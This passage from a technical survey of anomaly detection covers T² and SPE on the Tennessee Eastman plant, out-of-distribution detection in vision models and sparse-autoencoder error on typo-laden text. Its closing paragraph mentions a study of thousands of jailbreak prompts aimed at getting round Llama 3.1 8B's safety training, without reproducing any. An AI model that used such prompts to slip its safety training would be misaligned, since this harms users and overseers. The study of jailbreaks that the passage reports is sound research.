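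*Fault detection in industrial processes using canonical variate analysis* (Russell, Chiang and Braatz, 2000) used this plant to test PCA and two methods that account for time. *A comparison study of basic data-driven fault diagnosis and process monitoring methods* (Yin, Ding and colleagues, 2012) used it for a broader comparison. *Fault detection in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark process using dynamic principal components* (Rato and Reis, 2013) made an unusually fair comparison of T² and SPE. Rato and Reis found that theoretical limits can produce very different false alarm rates for different statistics, so they adjusted each limit until it gave 1 percent false alarms on a second fault-free run. Their PCA model has 17 components, which leaves 35 residual directions.

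The table converts their detection rates into the percentage of faulty samples that each statistic missed.

| Fault | What changes | Missed by T² | Missed by SPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ratio of A to C in the feed (step) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Amount of B in the feed (step) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | D feed temperature (step) | 96.4 | 99.4 |
| 4 | Reactor cooling water inlet temperature (step) | 78.2 | 2.0 |
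| 5 | Condenser cooling water inlet temperature (step) | 74.3 | 78.3 |
| 6 | Loss of A feed (step) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 | Loss of pressure in the C supply (step) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8 | A, B and C feed composition (random) | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 9 | D feed temperature (random) | 96.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | C feed temperature (random) | 63.3 | 84.6 |
| 11 | Reactor cooling water inlet temperature (random) | 58.6 | 36.2 |
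| 12 | Condenser cooling water inlet temperature (random) | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 13 | Reaction rate (slow drift) | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| 14 | Reactor cooling water valve (sticking) | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 15 | Condenser cooling water valve (sticking) | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| 16 | Undisclosed | 82.6 | 86.3 |
| 17 | Undisclosed | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 18 | Undisclosed | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| 19 | Undisclosed | 88.5 | 94.1 |
| 20 | Undisclosed | 66.0 | 57.7 |
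| 21 | Feed valve fixed in one position | 63.8 | 58.6 |

Neither statistic is better overall. T² and SPE each missed fewer samples than the other on ten faults, and they tied on one. T² missed 43.4 percent of samples on average and SPE missed 39.7 percent, but almost all of this gap comes from fault 4, where SPE detected nearly everything and T² almost nothing. No fault shows the reverse, and the largest advantage for T² is about 21 percentage points, on fault 10.

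### Three faults explained

In fault 4, the temperature of the reactor's cooling water suddenly changes. Warmer water removes less heat at the same flow, so the control loop increases the flow until the reactor is back at its set temperature. The sensor list in the online tutorial *Process monitoring using PCA* shows that the plant does not measure the water's inlet temperature. The lasting sign of the fault is therefore a changed flow of cooling water, which Chiang and Braatz also identify as its clear effect. A higher flow normally comes with other signs that the reactor is producing more heat. Those signs are absent here, so the fault mostly affects the residual subspace. SPE missed 2 percent of the samples and T² missed 78 percent.

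Fault 6 cuts off reactant A. The measured flow of A drops to zero, and the control loop opens the feed valve fully. This breaks the usual correlation between valve position and flow, which SPE should detect at once. Without A, the reaction eventually stops, D and E build up in the reactor, and the pressure rises towards the safety limit of 2,950 kilopascals. Chiang and Braatz found 21 of the 52 variables outside their normal range after two hours and 46 after twenty hours. Changes this large were bound to raise both statistics. SPE missed about one of the 800 faulty samples and T² about nine, probably the first ones.

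The third example, fault 3, is a step change in the temperature of the D feed. No sensor measures that temperature either, but here the control loops seem to absorb the disturbance without any large, lasting change elsewhere. SPE raised an alarm on 0.6 percent of faulty samples, no better than its false alarm rate, and T² on 3.6 percent. Chiang and Braatz call faults 3, 9 and 15 unobservable. Their method, which compares each variable's recent distribution with its past distribution and checks pairs of causally linked variables, still missed 87 percent of the samples from fault 3, even with a false alarm rate of 4.6 percent.

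Calling fault 15 "unobservable" may be too strong. Rato and Reis predicted each new set of readings from those taken up to 17 samples earlier and monitored the prediction errors. One of their two statistics detected 38.5 percent of fault 15 samples, compared with 3.5 percent for ordinary T² at the same false alarm rate. Faults 3 and 9 remained almost undetectable.

The gain was much larger on fault 5, where misses fell from about 75 percent to 0.1 percent. Here, ordinary T² and SPE can drop back below their limits while the fault persists, because the control loops have compensated for it. An operator might then think the plant has recovered. A fault can therefore have a 75 percent miss rate even though it triggered an alarm at the start.

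At least one of the two prediction-based statistics had the highest detection rate on 19 of the 21 faults. On several of these faults, the improvement was far larger than any difference between T² and SPE. The new statistics also weight the prediction errors by their covariance in both the principal and residual subspaces, so this comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from prediction and how much from weighting.

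### Combined and weighted indices

Operators who prefer one chart to two can use Yue and Qin's combined index from 2001, which divides T² and SPE by their respective limits and adds the results. The sum needs its own control limit. In the 100-dimensional example from the previous section, the index averages 1.16 on normal data and its 1 percent limit is about 1.78. A point at 90 percent of both individual limits scores 1.8, so it raises an alarm even though neither statistic would alone.

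The combined index detects the shift of 50 along a principal direction about 83 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for separate T² and SPE alarms with the same overall false alarm rate. It detects the shift of 10 along a residual direction only about 74 percent of the time, while the separate alarms detect nearly all such shifts.

Dividing T² and SPE by their limits does not make their normal variations equal. On normal data in this example, T² varies by about 19 percent of its limit and SPE by about 11 percent, so random variation in T² hides part of the gain in SPE. The imbalance would be worse for a language model. With 3,000 residual directions of equal variance, SPE varies by only about 2.4 percent of its limit. Dividing each statistic by its standard deviation instead would give their normal variations equal weight.

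SPE can also miss small shifts when the residual variances are uneven, as in the previous section. To address this, *Fault detection and diagnosis strategy based on a weighted and combined index* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2018) uses a weighted combination of SPE and the weighted residual score, which is a T² computed from the residual directions. Zhang and colleagues report that the index was effective on a numerical example and on the Tennessee Eastman process.

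### Small shifts that persist

All these statistics use one sample at a time, so a fault that moves the plant only slightly may never push a sample over the limit, even if the fault lasts for days.

*Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar, 2026) includes an example of a diesel engine fault. The engine's exhaust system periodically cleans a catalyst that stores nitrogen oxides, and during cleaning the ratio of air to fuel should stay in a narrow range. In the fault, the ratio drops too low. Each observation is a set of curves that track the ratio and five engine variables, including speed and boost pressure, over two seconds.

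An existing chart predicts the ratio curve from the other five and applies T² and SPE to the prediction error of each observation. Over 20 faulty observations, T² rose slightly but crossed its limit only once, and SPE never did. The single crossing is weak evidence that the chart detected the fault, because about 18 percent of normal runs of 20 observations would contain at least one false alarm at the rate Forcina and colleagues chose for their own chart, which is one per 100 observations.

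Forcina and colleagues' own chart accumulates evidence across observations. After each observation, it re-estimates the relationship between the ratio and the engine variables, giving each past observation 95 percent of the weight of the one after it, and then applies T² and SPE to the estimated coefficients. T² signalled at the tenth faulty observation and kept rising until the end of the run. This is a single run, and part of each normal curve was generated from a model because the real recordings all contained the fault. But the simulations were consistent with this result, as the accumulating chart detected shifts sooner than the single-observation chart in every scenario, with the largest advantage for small and medium shifts. Accumulation may not explain the whole difference, because the two charts also monitor different quantities.

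The benefit of accumulation is easiest to calculate for a single variable. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) updates a running value z with each new observation x:

new z = r · x + (1 − r) · old z

With r = 0.05 and independent observations, the standard deviation of z in normal operation settles at about 0.16 times that of a single observation. A lasting shift of one standard deviation is hard to notice in any one observation, but it moves z by 2.5 of z's own standard deviations after 10 observations, 4 after 20 and eventually 6.2.

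MacGregor and Kourti describe a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart that adds up a distance such as T², subtracts a fixed allowance at each step and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. Suppose T² averages 10 on normal data, its limit is 23.2 and the allowance is 12. In normal operation the total keeps falling back towards zero. If a fault raises the average T² to 15, most individual values stay below the limit, but the total grows by about 3 per observation until it triggers an alarm.

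Adding up T² values discards the direction of each deviation, so another version adds the deviations as vectors and measures the length of the sum. Random deviations partly cancel in this sum, while a constant shift accumulates. The same approach also works in the residual subspace, where it can reveal a small, steady shift that never raises SPE above its limit.

Accumulation might also help with the hardest Tennessee Eastman faults. T² raised alarms on about 3.5 percent of samples from faults 3, 9 and 15, which could be a weak effect of the faults or just a difference between normal runs. Du and Du's *Fault Detection using Empirical Mode Decomposition based PCA and CUSUM* combines PCA with a CUSUM to detect three of this plant's faults.

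One observation is usually enough to detect a large, sudden fault, so accumulating evidence over several observations brings little benefit. Accumulation also makes false alarms more likely when successive observations are correlated, as they are in most plants, because a harmless fluctuation can last long enough to build up like a fault. Rato and Reis found this correlation in both T² and SPE on normal Tennessee Eastman data. An operator therefore has to set the limits of an accumulating chart on unbroken stretches of normal data, because shuffling the samples would remove the correlation and make the limits too low.

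## Unfamiliar images and the features of vision models

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns every picture to one of them, even if the picture shows something not on the list. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a crab that a classifier confidently labels as clapping. To test anomaly detectors, researchers train a classifier on one collection of images, treat that collection as normal, and measure how well a detector's score separates it from another collection. Most detectors use the activation from the last layer before the class outputs, which vision papers call a feature vector. It usually has between a few hundred and about two thousand entries.

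An anomaly is far OOD if it differs greatly from the normal images, for example a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. It is near OOD if the difference is subtle, for example an animal whose species is not one of the classifier's classes. Vision papers report AUROC in percent, so random guessing scores 50.

### Directions that hardly help classification

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) makes the most direct comparison of the two subspaces. It studies a detector that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, which was among the best of its time. The detector computes the Mahalanobis distance from an activation to the mean of each class and takes the smallest. All classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary around their class means. The usual explanation for the detector's success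 was that Lee and colleagues had derived its score from the classifier's confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted this because the derivation requires every class to have the same covariance, which is implausible when the activations of different classes tend to spread out from the origin at different angles.

Kamoi and Kobayashi therefore split the distance into parts. They used a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. The anomalies were photographs of house numbers from SVHN. Components 1 to 9 of the 512, which make up T² with k = 9, gave an AUROC of 88.09. Components 10 to 512, which make up the weighted residual score, gave 94.05. All 512 together gave 93.92, and the Euclidean distance from the mean gave 89.33.

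The scores of 94.05 and 93.92 are close mostly because dropping the first nine directions changes the squared Mahalanobis distance very little. On normal data each direction adds about 1 to it, so those nine contribute less than 2 percent of the total. The six-point gap between T² and the weighted residual score is more informative. But T² sums nine terms and the residual score sums 503, so the gap does not show that a typical residual direction is more useful than a typical principal one. The test did not include SPE.

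Kamoi and Kobayashi also trained a simple classifier on parts of the activation. It labelled 94.1 percent of images correctly with the first nine components, the same as with all 512, and 20.5 percent with the other 503, compared with 10 percent for guessing. For this test they measured the components around the overall mean instead of the class means. When they repeated the detection test that way, components 10 to 512 scored 93.94. Nine is a natural cutoff for this classifier because the means of ten classes, measured from the overall mean, span at most nine directions, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call the choice arbitrary.

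Directions that are almost useless for classifying images can still be the best for detecting unfamiliar ones, probably because of how a classifier learns. Training spreads the ten classes apart, so normal activations vary most along the directions that separate them. A house number has edges and colours that partly match those of trucks or birds, and its coordinates along these directions often fall within the wide normal range. Along the other directions, normal activations stay within a narrow range, but training never included house numbers, so it did nothing to keep their activations within that range. Kamoi and Kobayashi found that SVHN activations had a larger standard deviation than normal ones even along components with very little normal variance. The same was true of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err.

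Such deviations can leave the classifier's confidence unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work that altered images heavily while moving their activations only along directions that have no effect on the class outputs. The altered images looked unlike any training image, but the classifier remained just as confident.

If the Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's confidence use different information, combining them should help. Kamoi and Kobayashi combined a version of the distance with ODIN, a confidence score, then tuned the combination on SVHN and tested it on an anomaly set not used in tuning. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, the distance alone scored 74.1, ODIN 68.2 and the combination 86.3. For another network, the combination lowered the score from 85.1 to 70.0, so weights tuned on one kind of anomaly do not always suit another.

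### Residual length and class outputs

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, dropped the weighting. Their feature reconstruction error is the square root of SPE, so it ranks inputs in the same order. They fitted a separate PCA to each class and kept enough components to explain 99.5 percent of the variance. In the last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, 29 of 512 directions were enough, and the residual scored 96.7 against SVHN, versus 95.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. The residual did better in five of the six last-layer comparisons, which covered three training sets with two sets of anomalies each.

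At an earlier layer of the same network, SPE scored 48.5 and the Mahalanobis distance 86.4. Activations at this layer have 256 entries, and PCA needed 239 directions to explain 99.5 percent of their variance. That leaves only 17 for SPE, which may be why it did no better than guessing. Ndiour and colleagues suggest instead that activations at earlier layers follow curved shapes that PCA cannot fit, and a non-linear version of PCA did raise the score to 92.4. Both explanations may be right. Keeping a fixed share of the variance can leave SPE very few residual directions, so an operator should check how many remain at each layer.

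Wang and colleagues combined the residual with the class outputs. A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits to probabilities. ViM adds one more logit for an imaginary class of anomalies, equal to the residual length times a constant α. They set α so that, on training images, the extra logit is on average as large as the largest ordinary one. The probability of the imaginary class is the anomaly score, and it ranks images in the same order as

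α · (residual length) − log(e^l₁ + … + e^l_C)

where l₁ to l_C are the ordinary logits. The second term is an existing detector, the energy score, which is high when all the logits are low.

For example, if the largest logit averages 10 and the residual length averages 5, α is 2. If an image has a largest logit of 12, negligible other logits and a residual length of 5, the extra logit is 10 and the imaginary class has a probability of about 12 percent. If the residual length is 8 instead, the extra logit is 16 and the probability is about 98 percent.

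The table gives AUROCs for BiT, a large network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Texture contains close-ups of surfaces, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs that Wang and colleagues had people check one by one. ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool detectors.

| Score | Texture | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | Average |
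|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 81.09 | 84.47 | 84.77 | 63.59 | 78.48 |
| Residual length | 97.66 | 76.76 | 80.58 | 81.57 | 84.14 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.33 | 85.70 | 83.10 | 80.37 | 86.62 |
| ViM | 98.92 | 89.30 | 91.54 | 83.87 | 90.91 |

The residual alone worked very well on Texture but poorly on iNaturalist. The average residual length was 8.16 on Texture, 4.65 on iNaturalist, and 5.04 and 5.16 on the other two sets. The AUROCs follow the same order. An unfamiliar flower has petals and leaves like the flowers in the training set, so most of its activation fits the principal subspace. Class information helps more with such images, and the energy score was nearly eight points better than the residual on iNaturalist.

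ViM had the best average on all six networks that Wang and colleagues tested, although it led the Mahalanobis distance by only 0.2 points on one of them, a vision transformer (ViT). The Mahalanobis distance beat the residual length on five of the six. The Mahalanobis distance also uses the class means and the principal subspace, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting.

### The length of an activation

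On other networks, the plain PCA residual can perform little better than chance. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report an AUROC of 74.82 for it with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 57.44 with ImageNet-1K. One cause is that activations differ in length as well as direction. Suppose the mean is at the origin and a typical normal activation has length 10 and a residual of 2. Its SPE is 4, or 4 percent of its squared length. An anomaly with length 5 and a residual of 1.9 has an SPE of 3.6, although the residual makes up 14 percent of its squared length. SPE therefore ranks the anomaly as more normal, and dividing every activation by its length first would reverse the order.

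*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) makes this division the first step of its detector. Kernel PCA transforms the data before applying PCA, so that flat subspaces in the transformed data correspond to curved surfaces in the original. In the simplest version of the detector, the transformation is just the scaling to length 1. The residual from this version scored 83.86 on ImageNet-1K, and Shen and colleagues report 91.28 for it on CIFAR-10. Both scores are much higher than those of plain PCA, though some of the ImageNet gain may come from differences between the networks in the two papers.

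The second version also passes the scaled activation through 4,096 random cosine functions, which give similar outputs for nearby activations and nearly unrelated outputs for distant ones. PCA on these outputs scored 87.53 on ImageNet-1K, compared with 85.01 for the distance to the nearest training activations and 55.47 for the Mahalanobis distance. The nearest-neighbour method needed about 20 gibibytes to store its training activations and 16 milliseconds per image, while kernel PCA needed 29 mebibytes and less than a tenth of a millisecond.

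The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem with length. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that the distance can closely track the length of the activation, so anomalies with short activations are classified as normal. Scaling each activation to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance is again the remedy. It also makes the data better fit the distance's assumption of Gaussian classes with a shared covariance.

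The benefit of scaling depends heavily on the network. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 18 detectors on ImageNet-1K. With a ResNet-50, scaling raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 74.10 to 95.13 on far anomalies and from 55.44 to 74.71 on near ones. With a vision transformer, whose unscaled distance already scored 92.65 on far anomalies, the gain was only 0.6 points. A poor result for T², SPE or the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations may therefore be due more to varying activation lengths than to the choice of subspace.

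### Learned reconstruction

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. PCA reconstruction does the same with a flat subspace, while an autoencoder can follow a curved surface. An autoencoder trained on normal data can rebuild some anomalies well, although researchers often assume it will rebuild them badly. In *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018) trained an autoencoder with a code of 16 numbers on handwritten zeros. It rebuilt some other digits more accurately than it rebuilt about half of the zeros in the test set.

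They attribute this to the surface extending beyond the region the normal data occupy. If all normal points lie on one stretch of a line, an autoencoder may learn to reconstruct every point on that line, however far out. An anomaly far out on the line then has a small reconstruction error but an unusual code, as when the two thermometers both read 3 and the SPE was 0.

To fix this, they added the Mahalanobis distance between an image's code and the average normal code to the reconstruction error. They first divided each term by its standard deviation on held-out normal images, so that neither would dominate the sum. For a linear autoencoder trained to minimise squared error, the squared code distance is T² and the squared reconstruction error is SPE. The hybrid is therefore a non-linear version of using T² and SPE together.

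Denouden and colleagues treated each digit in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. At the code length where plain reconstruction error worked best, the hybrid had the higher AUROC for eight of the ten digits. It raised AUROC from 77.8 to 83.6 for the digit 8, but lowered it from 92.0 to 80.2 for the digit 5, where the code had only two numbers.

The hybrid helped most when the code was too long for plain reconstruction error to work well. With the digit 2 as normal, plain error scored 90.0 with a code of 4 numbers and 69.6 with 64, probably because the larger network could rebuild almost any digit. The hybrid scored 93.7 with the longer code. But when the code had about as many numbers as the image had pixels, the hybrid fell to 59.9, below plain error at 65.2, so it still requires a sensible code length.

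These autoencoders rebuilt pixels, but *MaRS* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2026) applies one to the activations of a general-purpose vision transformer, compressing each activation from 384 numbers to 128 and then reconstructing it. It subtracts the reconstruction from the original activation and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the difference, using the covariance of such differences in normal data. This is a weighted residual score with an autoencoder in place of PCA.

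The tests used medical images. In the tissue tests, the normal images showed cells from tumour slides. The anomalies came from different scanners, from other cancers and species (near anomalies), or from unrelated kinds of cell sample (far anomalies). The X-ray test treated adult chests as normal and children's chests as anomalies. The skin test treated melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment-producing cells, as anomalies and other lesions as normal.

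| Score | Tissue, other scanners | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder error | 86.48 | 77.80 | 99.87 | 92.73 | 50.90 | 81.56 |
| PCA residual | 92.09 | 82.92 | 100.00 | 92.90 | 57.25 | 85.03 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.56 | 83.80 | 99.99 | 93.09 | 57.24 | 85.34 |
| MaRS | 93.43 | 83.43 | 99.98 | 94.00 | 59.24 | 86.01 |

Weighting raised the autoencoder's average by almost 4.5 points. Without weighting, the autoencoder did 3.5 points worse than the PCA residual, so the curved surface alone gave no advantage. The comparison does not include a weighted PCA residual, which might do as well as MaRS with no neural network to train.

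MaRS's lead over Mahalanobis++ is small. Di Salvo and colleagues found it statistically significant across three training runs and five tests, but the fifteen comparisons are not independent because every run used the same five tests. MaRS also has the practical advantage of needing no class labels, whereas Mahalanobis++ uses them to compute the class means.

To explain the benefit of weighting, Di Salvo and colleagues split the autoencoder's residuals into principal components. Fewer than a third of the components accounted for over 90 percent of the variance among normal images. For each component, they divided the average squared residual of the anomalies by that of normal images. This energy ratio was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance components as in the high-variance ones. Relative to normal variation, anomalies therefore stood out more in the directions that barely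 affect SPE and that the weighted score amplifies.

However, the anomalies in this analysis came from one of the far tissue sets, and on the far sets even the unweighted autoencoder scored 99.87. The 1.64 ratio is good evidence about where those anomalies lie, but weaker evidence about the scanner and skin tests, where weighting added seven or eight points.

The network's final step, layer normalisation, rescales each activation to a standard spread. Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual did better on activations taken after this step, while MaRS did better on those taken before it. Di Salvo and colleagues argue that the step evens out the variances and so hides the low-variance directions that MaRS relies on. Another possible reason is that the step discards the length of an activation, which carries useful information in these images. An operator can easily test both versions on a few known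 anomalies.

### Near anomalies

The skin test shows how badly all of these scores can do on near anomalies. MaRS had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors, 59.24, which means it scored a melanocytic lesion above a normal one only about 59 times in 100. Most of the better alternatives scored between 57 and 59, and plain autoencoder error was barely better than guessing. The reference set had just 1,535 images of varied lesions, and the network had no special training on skin. A classifier trained on both kinds of lesion would show whether the activations contain any information that distinguishes them.

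In some near-OOD tests, the high-variance directions are the useful ones, unlike in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) took CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. Both datasets contain small photographs of everyday things, but they share no classes. In the 120 directions with the most variance, the anomalies were clearly further from the nearest class mean than normal images were. In the remaining directions, the two groups were about equally far away, so those directions added only random variation to the full Mahalanobis distance, which scored 74.98.

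Ren and colleagues suggest that the leading directions represent what distinguishes one class from another, while the rest represent what all the images have in common. T² with k = 120 would keep the right directions in this case, but someone has to choose k. Their relative Mahalanobis distance avoids the choice by subtracting a second distance:

relative distance to class c = M_c − M₀

M_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, using the covariance around the class means. M₀ is the squared distance to the mean of all training data, using the overall covariance. The relative distance is M_c − M₀, and the anomaly score is its smallest value over all classes. Along a direction in which the classes do not differ, both terms use nearly the same mean and variance, so their contributions cancel. Using the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.98 to 81.08.

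The subtraction also cancels evidence of far anomalies that lies in directions the classes share. In Shin and Kim's results for a ResNet-50, applying it to the length-scaled Mahalanobis distance raised the near-OOD score from 74.71 to 75.75 but lowered the far-OOD score from 95.13 to 85.22. On two transformers, both changes were about a point or less.

Training a network further on normal data can matter more than the choice between the plain and relative distances. Ren and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with a vision transformer that had not been trained on CIFAR-100. The plain distance scored 67.19 and the relative distance 79.91. After further training on the normal classes, they scored 94.42 and 93.09. The pattern was the same for BERT, an early language model, in detecting requests that an assistant does not support. The relative distance led by 91.98 to 75.48 before such training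 and trailed by 97.62 to 97.92 after it. On DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria, the relative distance still led by 16 points after training, so the extra training does not always make it redundant.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix dynamically instead of fixing it in advance. In near-OOD tests with a small ResNet, this raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 68.78 to 79.83. It also improved detection with the relative Mahalanobis distance.

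Two papers from November 2026 return to subspaces. Shin and Kim's method, PLUS, adds a second score, with half weight, to that of an existing detector. The added score is similar to a T² computed separately for each class. Shin and Kim train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds an activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary, and find the 16 features most active in each class. The directions of these features span a small subspace for that class. The added score for a new image is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the class the classifier predicts, measured in that class's subspace.

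PLUS improved near-OOD detection in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. With a ResNet-50, it raised ViM's score from 72.04 to 77.37 and the length-scaled Mahalanobis distance's score from 74.71 to 78.23. The best combinations on the three main networks still scored only 81 to 82.

The subspace has to suit the class, since sixteen random directions gave no improvement over the length-scaled Mahalanobis distance alone. The leading principal components of each class, which give an actual T² per class, did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder's directions on two of the three main networks but 1.5 points worse on the ResNet-50. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring deviations within each class's own main directions, and a sparse autoencoder is only one way to find them.

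PLUS is weakest on textures, where Wang and colleagues found residual length to be strongest. On two transformers, the score that PLUS adds to a detector reached about 89 on iNaturalist when used alone, but only 74 to 78 on textures. A close-up of a surface contains no object that could be an unusual member of the predicted class, so it deviates little within that class's subspace. Adding PLUS lowered the texture scores of half the detectors on these two networks, by at most about 1.8 points.

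Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, learns one subspace from normal images and another from a large set of outliers, which are images from other classes that stand in for unknown anomalies. Training also adjusts the network so that each group fits its own subspace well and the other's badly. The detector then compares a new image's reconstruction errors in the two subspaces and flags the image if the outlier subspace fits it relatively well. It can therefore flag even an anomaly whose residual in the normal subspace is small.

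With ImageNet-1K as the normal data, RecOE scored 88.51 on near anomalies, compared with 81.51 for Mahalanobis++. On far anomalies it was slightly behind, with 93.60 against 94.78. Learning only the normal subspace, without the second one, lowered the average only slightly, from 91.06 to 90.58. Adjusting the network mattered more, since the average fell to 88.18 when Shen and colleagues left it unchanged and learned only the two subspaces. Mahalanobis++ averaged 88.14.

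The result also depends on the outliers. In a harder test, with 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE had an AUROC of 80.78. This was five points below a standard method that trains the classifier to make uncertain predictions on outliers. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of normal images, however, RecOE accepted fewer anomalies than the standard method (63.57 percent versus 69.17 percent).

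## Corrupted text and sparse autoencoder error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts an activation into many more numbers, called features, and keeps nearly all of them at zero, whereas the autoencoders in the previous section compress an activation into fewer numbers. Researchers mainly use SAEs to interpret language models, because a feature often tracks something a person can name, such as a city or an animal. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to detect text with typos and to study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

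### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE computes the features z of an activation x and then a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature, so the reconstruction is a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength zᵢ of its feature. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ · (sum of all zᵢ)

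The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature strength, which pushes most features to zero. For the language model Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues use an SAE that turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features.

The SAE's reconstruction error corresponds to SPE, because it is large when an activation contains something the learned directions cannot represent. The active features correspond to T², because they represent what the SAE can capture, and a detector can measure how unusual they are.

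Unlike PCA, however, an SAE has no fixed residual subspace. An SAE is overcomplete, meaning it has more features than the activation has dimensions, so its feature directions normally span the whole space. If 100 features are active, they span at most 100 dimensions, and the next activation may use a different 100 features. The same shift can therefore add to the reconstruction error of one activation and change the feature values of another.

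An SAE's error also depends on its active features, whereas in PCA a shift inside the principal subspace leaves SPE unchanged. The SAE's penalty makes every feature strength slightly too small. If a feature's true strength is a, the value that minimises (a − z)² + λz is z = a − λ/2, so λ/2 of that feature ends up in the error. With n active features at right angles, this shrinkage alone adds nλ²/4 to the squared error. Text that activates more features will therefore have a larger error, even if the SAE has learned all of them.

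### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine the two outputs into an energy score:

energy = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + sum of zᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here, s is the median squared error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on one example in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, and a feature active on one in ten has a weight of 2.2.

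If features were active independently, the negative log-probability of a set of active features would be a constant plus the sum of their weights, log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ). The feature half of the score is this sum with each weight multiplied by its feature's strength.

Like T², the feature half gives less weight to whatever varies a lot in normal data. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than a tenth of tokens. Some lie almost entirely within the first principal components, and others track position in a sentence or the topic of a passage.

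T² measures distance from a normal average, but the feature half does not. If a usually active feature is missing, T² would count that as a deviation, but the energy score falls if the feature's weight is positive. A feature active on more than half of the training examples has a negative weight, so activating it more strongly makes an input seem more normal. An anomaly that activates few features could therefore score below normal text.

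### Stories with typos

It is hard to know which text is unfamiliar to a large language model, so Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories. GPT-4 wrote this collection of simple stories, which should contain no typos. The model reads one character at a time, and each typo keeps the word's length, for example by swapping two neighbouring letters, so typos can't change the number of tokens.

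They then added typos to 50 stories and counted the distinct features active at layer 6 in each. The count rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelled words, and was nearly 30 percent higher when every word had a typo. The mean energy score rose from 527.9 on clean text to 568.7 when half the words had typos. The mean score was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare, so the score also changes with style.

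The appendix compares the energy score with the Mahalanobis distance and with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With typos in 20 percent of words, the AUROC was 0.815 for energy, 0.762 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.573 for entropy. With typos in 80 percent of words, the AUROCs were 0.999, 0.982 and 0.784. Energy and the Mahalanobis distance were almost uncorrelated at the lower typo rate, so combining them might work better than using either alone, but Suresh and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test SPE from a PCA of the same activations. That comparison would show whether the detector needs an SAE.

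For text with 80 percent typos, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean mean detected 99.8 percent of samples, with false alarms on 2.3 percent of clean ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduced detection to 88.6 percent, with false alarms on 0.2 percent of clean ones. Each score is an average over a whole sample, which probably helps detection a great deal.

Llama 3.1 8B's training data probably contained many typos. The model's mean energy on TinyStories rose from 771.8 to 858.9 with 80 percent typos, but the clean and corrupted scores overlapped more than in the small model. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 percent when 5 percent of the words in the questions had typos. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, accuracy fell from 53.7 to 46.3 percent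 with 75 percent typos, and the number of active features rose by about 10 percent.

The Llama feature counts are weaker evidence than the GPT-2 counts. In Llama, a misspelled word often splits into more tokens. If the count covers the whole prompt, as it did for GPT-2, some of the increase may come from the extra tokens.

### SAE features in jailbreak prompts

Suresh and colleagues tested 9,938 jailbreak prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model judged that 4,571 of them succeeded. They compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones, so their results don't show how well an SAE separates jailbreaks from ordinary requests.

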